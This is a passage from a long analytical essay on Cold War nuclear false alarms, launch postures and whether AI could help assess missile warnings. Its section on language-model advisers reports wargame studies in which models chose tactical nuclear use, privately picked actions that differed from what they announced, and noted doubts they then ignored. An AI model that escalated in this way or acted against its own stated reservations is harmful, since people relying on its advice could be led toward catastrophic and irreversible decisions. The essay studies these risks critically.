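Soviet practice was also changing, which is a more serious difficulty for Podvig. In the early 1980s the military began moving from ride-out to launch under attack, by which he means launching after the first explosions. The command system also made true launch on warning technically possible. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Russia could not rely on its satellites and radars for launch on warning in peacetime but seemed to have the option in a crisis, and that providing this option was almost certainly the warning system's main purpose. His case is therefore strongest for an alarm on an ordinary night, and would be weaker if Soviet leaders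 had already been expecting an attack and had raised the readiness of their forces.

Relations between the superpowers were tense in September 1983. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) quotes the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a Communist Party official, who wrote after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that the world could "fall victim to a nervous breakdown" of one of the two leaders. But nobody has produced evidence that the General Staff had put its missile forces on a crisis footing on the night of Petrov's false alarm, and Petrov himself did not think a surprise attack likely.

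The one later report of a Russian leader opening his command terminal is also doubtful. Boris Yeltsin said he had used it when radars detected the Norwegian rocket in January 1995. Podvig found no disinterested source who confirmed this. He also found some evidence, citing a message from Blair, that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the following day.

The records that would decide the matter are missing: the General Staff's log for the night, the investigating commission's report, and the orders then in force for when a duty officer confirmed a satellite warning. Podvig acknowledges that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent.

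On the existing evidence, a Soviet launch that night was very unlikely. A preliminary command was more plausible. It would have removed one barrier to a launch during a tense month and left the leaders depending on reports of explosions, which could presumably also be wrong.

If Podvig is right about the postures, the Soviet Union, which had the less reliable warning system, planned to wait longer before launching. He concludes that the American system was less likely to produce a serious false alarm, but that the overall chance of a mistaken launch may have been higher in the United States because its officers trusted their system more.

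### How one country's alarm could become the other's

Before their own satellites failed, Soviet leaders could read about American false alarms in the newspapers. On 14 November 1979, Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message about the alarm of five days earlier. He called it "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that "there should be no errors in such matters".

The Pentagon and Brzezinski took control of the reply to Brezhnev's message. Marshall Shulman thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying, and called a draft "gratuitously insulting". A mid-level State Department official delivered the reply to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. It described Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and assured him that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviet embassy answered that Moscow had not wanted a polemic and had raised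 a "profound and natural concern".

The Americans had a political reason for being so defensive. NATO was about to decide whether to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the State Department feared that Moscow would use the alarm to make the allies doubt American control of nuclear weapons. This supports the structural explanation in a different way, because rivalry made it harder for the two governments even to discuss a shared danger.

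After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert, raise their own, and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, brought up the false alarms with American officials. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told Dobrynin that there was no danger of war because people would check the signals.

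No published record shows Soviet forces going on alert in response to any of these alarms. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the November one before the newspapers reported it. Ten fighters and a command aircraft may have been too small and brief a reaction to provoke a Soviet response. In a crisis, both countries would have had more forces ready and would have been watching each other more closely. There is little experience to show how a false alarm would play out under those conditions, since Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, found that governments have rarely raised nuclear alert levels since 1962.

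On 11 September 2001, a coincidence brought this kind of coupling closer. Russian bombers were flying toward the United States and Canada in an exercise, and NORAD had scheduled its own exercise about a bomber attack from the former Soviet Union. One American fighter pilot who saw the Pentagon burning thought at first of Russian cruise missiles. When the Russian General Staff learned of the terrorist attacks, it recognized how its flights might look and called them off, which reduced the chance of a misunderstanding.

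The two governments could already ask each other about a suspicious warning over the hotline between Washington and Moscow, a set of teletype circuits. In the mid-1970s, the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming official message had usually taken about ten minutes, longer than the entire November alarm, which lasted six to eight.

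A protocol signed on 30 September 1976 was meant to save some of this time. Each government held agreed texts of six urgent messages, so the sender had to transmit only the word ATOM and a number:

| Message | Situation |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear explosion |
| ATOM 222 | The sender's missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
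| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with its warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone off course after a failed launch |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants the other side to explain |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants to prevent a misunderstanding of its own actions |

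The protocol took effect in March 1977 and apparently stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). ATOM 222 seems designed for a false alarm, and a government that received it had to urgently send any relevant information. But no known account of the alarms describes anyone using it. American officers resolved the alarms of 1979 and 1980 without consulting the senior officials who would have had to approve a message. A reply might not have helped much, since an attacker would also deny having launched anything.

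None of the messages on the list clearly covers the situation that worried Brezhnev, in which one country knows its alarm was false but its aircraft have already taken off. ATOM 666 comes closest, though a computer error is not obviously a nuclear incident.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy would be for both countries to plan to ride out an attack, though bombers could still take off on a warning. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure enough survived.

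Defenders of prompt launch reply that it makes an attack less likely. According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), an American research institute, adversaries cannot be sure of destroying land-based missiles that might leave before the warheads arrive, so they have less reason to attack them. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, carried a related argument that an attacker would have to use many warheads against the missiles because they are spread over five states.

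The second argument does not depend on launching early, because scattered silos would absorb those warheads even if the missiles stayed inside. The Heritage Foundation's argument does depend on it, but its strength also depends on what else would survive an attack. The United States has about 970 warheads deployed on submarines and 400 on land-based missiles, according to estimates in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, a summary from Argentina's defense university (UNDEF). An attacker who destroyed every silo would still face most of the submarines at sea. Prompt launch probably adds something to deterrence, but the country would not be defenseless without it.

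A president could also keep the capability and privately resolve never to use it. The attacker would still be uncertain, and a false alarm would be less dangerous. Podvig objects that a leader facing a convincing warning could reverse such a decision on the spot. The same weakness applies to a 1994 agreement under which the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other, because crews could restore the targets.

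Lowering alert levels, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles, would physically delay a launch. In peacetime this would give officers hours or days to discover an error. The standard objection is that in a crisis each government might rush to put its missiles back on alert before the other did. The side that finished first would have a temporary advantage, and the other would see the preparations and might feel that it had to act.

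Keeping only part of the force on high alert may not help either. Some proposals would have left each country with about 500 warheads on high alert. Podvig calculated that fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike under these proposals than with the forces of 2005, so Russia would still have a reason to launch early.

He suggested that countries secretly take their missiles off alert. Other governments would have to assume the missiles were ready, so they could not choose a safe moment to attack, but nothing could be launched at once during a false alarm. The proposal is clever and would need no treaty. But it deals with accidents better than with mutual fear, because each country would still believe the other could strike at any moment. Military officers would also have to keep their own unreadiness secret for years.

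Sharing warning data seems less controversial. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow, but it never opened. Podvig was skeptical of the idea because, in a crisis, a country that detected something the other had not reported might suspect deception or tampering. He also worried that repairing Russia's warning system would increase Russian officers' trust in it more than the repairs justified.

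These risks are real, but they apply much less to notifying other countries of launches in advance. The two governments already do this through risk reduction centers, which are separate from the hotline and have no role in managing crises. The weak point of such arrangements is getting the notice to the people who need it. Norway had announced its rocket launch, but the notice apparently never reached the Russian radar operators.

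### American and Russian postures in late 2026

Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticized prompt launch, but neither took American missiles off alert. As a candidate, Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert created "unacceptable risks". Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, in the American sense of the term.

The Trump administration has shown little interest in changing this. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators there would be no formal nuclear posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term had been "very good" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). That policy, from 2018, allows nuclear use in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including those on warning and command systems. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic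 forces, expired in February 2026 (Gebara 2026, testimony to Congress). It was unclear whether the administration would add warheads (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*).

The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms reductions, objects most to a requirement that American forces be able to destroy enemy missiles before they launch. Its *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* argues that this requirement encourages Russia and China to fire sooner in a crisis. This is Schelling's problem again, because the American targeting plan raises L for the other side.

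Russian leaders now mention launch on warning openly. Vladimir Putin described something very close to it in October 2018. The doctrine he approved in 2020 lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. A revision in November 2024 extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons, without stating that they must be nuclear. *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия* (Савенко, 2026) explained that separate changes to the conditions for answering a conventional attack replaced a threat to the existence of the state with a "critical" threat to its sovereignty or territory. The president still decides in each case.

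It is unclear how closely these words describe actual procedure. Podvig points out that governments publish doctrine partly to make attackers uncertain, and that the geography that led the Soviet Union to prefer waiting has not changed. But Russia is technically able to launch on warning, and he thinks a real move to that posture would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

In October 2026 Putin urged countries to avoid using nuclear weapons. But in November Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that the doctrine in effect permits a preventive nuclear strike when the country's existence is at stake, according to Рутковская (2026), in *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара*, a report by the state outlet Vesti. The same month Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026),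 in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Public pressure has had some effect on what Russia says about its weapons. When Putin ordered his strategic forces to higher readiness in February 2022, the UN General Assembly voted to deplore the decision. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) recounts that Russian officials then denied planning to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began to refer to the conditions in their doctrine. But outsiders can judge a public threat much more easily than a launch procedure, and they cannot tell whether the General Staff would still wait for an explosion before asking for a launch order.

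## Would AI assess an attack warning better?

Computers have long helped judge whether an attack warning is real. The American warning satellites of the 1970s used automatic pattern matching to separate missile exhaust from background clutter, according to *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists report on modernizing nuclear command (Hays, 2026). Oko's computer classified bright spots as missiles without waiting for an operator. Engineers wrote the rules these programs followed. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, so its performance depends heavily on which examples its developers can find.

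AI could do three jobs in a warning system: classify a sensor's signals, for instance by deciding whether a point of infrared light is a missile; combine reports from many sensors into one picture (data fusion); and recommend a response. A system that does one of these jobs well may do another badly, and the errors of 1979 to 1983 would have tested each job differently.

### What the American military plans

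The United States is rebuilding much of its warning system. In October, Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the 1970s design and was preparing to field a new network. In September, Peck (2026) described in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* a search for AI that could reduce the confusion of missile defense. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated and expects that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

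Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, which closely match the probable causes of the false alarms of October 1979 and September 1983. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data.

Strategic Command, which now controls American nuclear forces, talks more about AI's role in decisions. Its former commander, General Anthony Cotton, argued in October 2024 that AI would provide "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In March 2025 he told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that it needed data scientists to do so.

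His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, gave more detail in an August 2026 speech reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst noticed them, which would give leaders more warning. He said it could also provide wargaming and decision-support tools that model missions quickly. But he thought the country was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology, partly because agencies keep their data in separate systems.

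These are mostly plans. Hays wrote that, as of January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

### Replaying the old alarms

A better classifier would have been most likely to help in October 1979, when the radar at Mount Hebo registered an old rocket body as a missile. Objects often fall out of orbit, so engineers could collect many examples and train a program to recognize them. The program could also check each track against the catalogue of orbiting objects faster than an officer could by telephone.

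The 1983 alarm is a harder case. A program trained on pictures of American test launches might have learned, as Petrov had, what a real missile looked like, and reported that none was visible. But Oko's designers had apparently not foreseen the reflection that caused the alarm. It depended on a rare alignment, so examples from the system's first years would have included few like it, or none. A classifier can assign an input to one of its categories with high confidence even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

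Engineers can add a check that flags unfamiliar signals, and this might well have caught the reflection in 1983. But nobody has data from a real mass attack, so a real one would be unfamiliar too. A program that discounted all unfamiliar signals could miss it, while treating them all as threats would repeat the 1983 error. The accurate output would be "unknown", which would leave the officer who received it in roughly Petrov's position.

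Testing cannot remove this uncertainty. If a program makes no errors in n independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 999 conferences about possible threats. A program that classified all 999 correctly could still have an error rate of 0.3 percent. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences a year, that would mean about three errors every four years. Even this limit assumes that future events resemble those in the test.

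In November 1979, a better classifier might have made things worse. The false attack came from software written to imitate a real one. There are no recordings of mass attacks, so developers would have to train a classifier on simulations. The software's test data would then have looked just like the attacks the classifier was trained to detect.

In June 1980 a faulty chip corrupted a message that had correctly reported zero missiles. A more accurate program would have produced the same message, and the chip would still have corrupted it.

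An automatic comparison could have helped in both November 1979 and June 1980. At SAC, it might have worked like this:

1. The program reads the number of missiles on NORAD's display and the number in the direct satellite feed.
2. It confirms that the satellites and their links are working, because an empty feed could mean either no launches or no data.
3. It allows for the order in which the sensors should respond.
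4. If NORAD's display shows missiles that the satellites should have detected but did not, it marks the display as doubtful and alerts both posts.

An ordinary program, without machine learning, could have caught the false missiles on SAC's display on 3 June within seconds. Its location would have mattered more than its sophistication. Inside Cheyenne Mountain, ahead of the faulty circuit board, it would have missed the error because the missile counts there were still correctly zero.

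| Alarm | Would a better classifier have helped? | Would an automatic comparison have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979: falling rocket body | Probably | Probably, since no second radar confirmed the track |
| November 1979: simulated attack | No, and it might have added false confidence | Yes |
| June 1980: faulty chip | No | Yes |
| September 1983: reflected sunlight | Perhaps, if it had learned what a real launch looked like | Only a little, because the radars could not yet have seen a missile |

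AI would be more useful for comparisons that are hard to write as rules, such as those between sensors that differ in accuracy and delay, some of which may be jammed or broken. When the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, officers needed to narrow down a wide range of possible impact points as the tracks developed. A program that combined all the tracks might have done this sooner, but someone would still have had to work out why the Soviet Union had launched them.

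### RYAN and the risk of attack

Correll's hope that AI will flag signs of change early has a Soviet precedent. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered his officers not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In *The 1983 War Scare*, a collection of declassified records, Jones (2013) calls it the largest peacetime intelligence operation in history.

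Much of it relied on people. A directive of February 1983 gave KGB stations abroad 20 tasks, including finding out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive considers many of these signs very poor indicators of an attack. Others, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real attack.

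The KGB also had a computer model, VRYAN. The main account of it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The review drew on secret sources and qualified many of the details with "reportedly". According to this account, military and economic specialists developed the model in the 1970s, and the KGB told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the strategic balance properly without one.

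The model's database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, which quotes the review. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The elements reflected what Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

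From all this the program calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | The combined military, economic and political power of the United States |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB would tell leaders that it could not guarantee the country's security |

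The score did not directly measure preparations for an attack. KGB analysts treated a falling score as a warning because they assumed that the United States might strike once it had decisive superiority. Better data could not have corrected that assumption. If the Soviet economy weakened, the score would fall and the danger would seem to grow, even if nothing had changed in Washington.

The model's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. One passage in the review, whose source is still blacked out, indicates that the Soviet Union would have attacked preemptively within weeks of its score falling below 40. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which was apparently not connected to any military operational plan. The Politburo received a report every month, but the Board could not tell how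 much these reports influenced the Politburo's thinking. The Board suspected that a computed score appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

The evidence that Soviet fear was real is stronger than the evidence that a computer caused it. The CIA (1997) concluded in a historical study that the intelligence alert and the war scare reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. Jones thinks they involved both fear and propaganda. An American intelligence estimate of 1988 suggested only that the computer model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

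VRYAN has no known link to Petrov's alarm, but its score was an estimate of how likely an attack was before any sensor had detected one. In the earlier worked example, changing that estimate raised the chance that a confirmed alarm was real from 11 to 93 percent. If a modern system both estimated the risk of war and assessed incoming alarms, an error in the risk estimate could distort its assessment of an alarm. Keeping the two separate would at least let officers see how much of a warning came from the sensors.

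### Asking a language model for advice

Most recent experiments on AI advice use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

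The simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told that the change was unintended.

| How far the model went | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
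| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it should. Its 14 percent represents two games, and in both it chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule raised to all-out war. In Gemini's single case, the model chose all-out war deliberately.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is the most worrying result for missile warning, where there is always a deadline. Payne acknowledges, however, that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios and that he could not fully separate the effects of the two. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

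These were contests with winners and losers, which may have encouraged escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used separate questions instead. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Versions of the scenarios differed in which country the model was advising and how they described the threat. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

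In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

This seems inconsistent with the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's games. The gap is partly due to the length of his games, which averaged about 16 turns, because using a tactical weapon once was enough to count. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so on every turn, it would use one in 28 percent of games (1 − 0.98^16). The rest of the gap presumably comes from the way conflicts built up over a game, the pressure to win and the different choice of models. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models alone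 cannot explain the remaining gap.

Inconsistency may be a worse fault in an adviser than aggression. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a commander who asked twice might get quite different advice.

Some of this variation comes from a setting that controls how randomly a model selects its words. Developers could make the answers more repeatable by lowering this setting, but that would not improve the judgment in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

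The models' advice also depended on which country was acting. The share of nuclear options averaged 31 percent across the models when that country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. It is harder to defend the effect of adding a few sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not significantly change it for the other five models.

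Earlier experiments also gave grounds for caution. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that most models escalated suddenly in wargames between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Jensen's team had no human answers for comparison, so its figures cannot show whether the models were more or less willing than officials to threaten nuclear force.

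Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. A more basic limitation is that neither of the 2026 studies tested a duty officer's job, which is to decide whether a reported attack is happening. The models received a description of a crisis and had to choose a response. Jensen and colleagues' list of answers did not include requesting more information, which is what the officers did first in each of the false alarms.

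A useful adviser would also have to recognize when it was unsure and let that affect its advice. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of further escalation, but threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. In a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could bias it toward worst-case interpretations, but it chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the final turn.

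A model's output can include a doubt that the model then fails to act on. Software that advised a warning center would need a rule for what to do after flagging a doubt, such as checking another sensor before recommending anything.

### Would faster analysis give leaders more time?

The best argument for using AI in missile warning is speed. In the simplified crisis model described earlier, halving the average time needed to resolve an alarm, from 3.5 to 1.75 minutes, would help as much as doubling the time to decide. With ten minutes to decide, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm in a 30-day crisis would fall from 50 to 4 percent.

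That is probably optimistic, because it assumes that AI would speed up the hard cases as much as the easy ones. Some of the time in past alarms also went to things other than analysis. On 3 June 1980 NORAD gave its first all clear within minutes, and officers spent most of the next half hour dealing with false displays that kept returning and following procedures. In 1983 the computer's own checks had already confirmed the attack when Petrov doubted it, and faster checks would have brought him to the same doubt a little sooner.

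Commanders might also use the time they saved to act earlier. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior officers saw a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense. Speed makes sense there because an interceptor launched too late is useless, and launching one by mistake is much less dangerous than launching a nuclear missile by mistake. For nuclear command, Hays recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. He warns that automation could lead commanders to act before other sensors confirm the first report.

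AI could also recreate the common-cause failures of 1979. If NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon each had an AI assistant, but all the assistants ran the same model or took their data from the same computer, their matching assessments would be little better evidence than the four matching displays of November 1979. To get real cross-checks, the military would need separate data, and preferably models from different developers with different training.

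An enemy could also exploit such a system, and Hays lists manipulated data and deception among the risks of AI in nuclear command. An attacker who understood a classifier might disguise real launches as something harmless, or set off false alarms until officers stopped trusting it. Older systems could be deceived too, and Hart and Goldwater had already worried about a real attack that began with false data. With machine learning, however, even the developers may not know which small change in a signal would fool the program.

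AI could also make an error harder to catch by hiding signs that the data are wrong. In June 1980, the erratic numbers on the displays helped officers recognize that the alarms were false. A language model asked to summarize those numbers might have hidden the erratic pattern behind a fluent account of a growing attack. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig raises a related problem by imagining officers looking at an AI-generated assessment instead of a row of digits. They could still telephone NORAD, but the call might not establish whether the warning was real if NORAD's staff did not know how the software had reached its conclusion.

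He doubts that the technology matters as much as the design of the command system and the assumptions behind it. The comparison of the alarms supports him on design, because the most useful addition in 1979 and 1980 would have been a simple program in the right place. If the military gives officers an AI assessment, it could display the raw satellite and radar readings beside it, sent by a separate route. Officers could then make the same check that exposed the false attacks in 1979 and 1980.

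## Does keeping a human in control remove the danger?

People were in control throughout the alarms of June 1980. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig concluded from them that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". Officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers and kept working through their checklists. By his reconstruction, NORAD had reported three times on 3 June that it saw no attack before it issued the formal "no" that everyone seemed to be waiting for.

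Harold Brown was more reassuring, telling Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June that the human safeguards "have worked well". He explained that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers had known from the beginning that each alarm was probably false.

Both accounts can be true, because the officers judged for themselves whether a warning was real but had to follow instructions in much of what they did. SAC's controller could doubt the display and still have to send crews to the bombers. Brown cared most about preventing irreversible steps, and those needed further orders, so he had good grounds for confidence. Podvig identified a different weakness, that a person can correctly disbelieve a warning and still act on it.

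Podvig also doubts that judgment is independent of the checklist. Commanders who assume an attack could come at any minute will write procedures to match, and the same assumption will affect what their officers consider sound judgment. An officer trained to share Hart and Goldwater's worry that a real attack might begin with false data has reason to be afraid even when he can see the data are wrong.

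### How much can Petrov's case prove?

Petrov's decision is weak evidence of how often officers in his position would be right, though it is the usual example of human judgment correcting a faulty machine. By the usual statistical standard, one success rules out only success rates below 5 percent, since at 5 percent the first officer tested would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Petrov put his own odds of being right at 50-50, and he knew the system unusually well. He was on duty only because he was standing in for a friend, who might have decided differently.

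The evidence is also skewed by which cases became public. People know about Petrov because he doubted the alarm. If he had confirmed it and his superiors had then rejected it, the Soviet military would have had strong reason to keep the episode quiet.

In the mid-1970s malfunction, about 30 Soviet missile command centers received an order to go on combat alert and only one obeyed. This is better evidence because it involved more people, and it suggests that skepticism was common. It also shows the limits of relying on individuals. If each center independently had a one in 30 chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey was about 64 percent. A command system therefore has to be safe even when someone in it makes the wrong decision.

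### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert (an error of commission) or to miss a real problem because no alert sounded (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both errors have contributed to deaths in war. In 2003 Patriot air defense missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According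 to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Brown feared in June 1980 that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one. Such distrust is especially hard to correct because experience supports it. None of the 999 NORAD conferences about possible threats from 1977 to 1983 concerned a real attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without checking it would have had a perfect record. A good record with false alarms therefore cannot show that an officer would recognize a real attack.

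### Testing military judgment

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in 2024, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer after seeing it.

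Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. People who had got every practice round right also changed their answers less often than people who had got them all wrong. These differences are modest, and changing an answer was often right. But the results suggest that a little familiarity with AI may make people more trusting than either none or a lot.

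In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

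The study also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis counted 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would have been counted as rejecting the advice.

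The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, because it remained after the researchers allowed for AI background and performance in practice. They think military and AI training may explain it, but they did not test this. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Another good sign is that the cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 percent).

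Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can do the same harm even when the operator is unbiased, if commanders tell their staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. SAC's alert rule of June 1980 had much the same effect, so training the controller to be more skeptical would have changed little.

### Advice from experts' machines and chatbots

Medicine offers better evidence about people who are already expert at a task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

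In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

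In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, and they let participants decline to answer any question.

| Who was answering | Correct when the AI was right or absent | Correct when the AI was wrong |
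|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Physicians trained in AI | 85% | 73% (only half the recommendations were wrong) |
| People answering film questions, with no money at stake | 28% | 10% |

The physicians' loss looks small partly because it is an average over all six cases. If the three correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss from the wrong ones was about twice what the table suggests.

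The mammogram experiment is the closest to missile warning because the suggestions were reliable before they were wrong. A good classifier might deal correctly with falling debris and routine launches for years, then encounter something like the sunlight of 1983, when its users would have good reason to trust it. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found the same problem. Users made more automation-bias errors when a system had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

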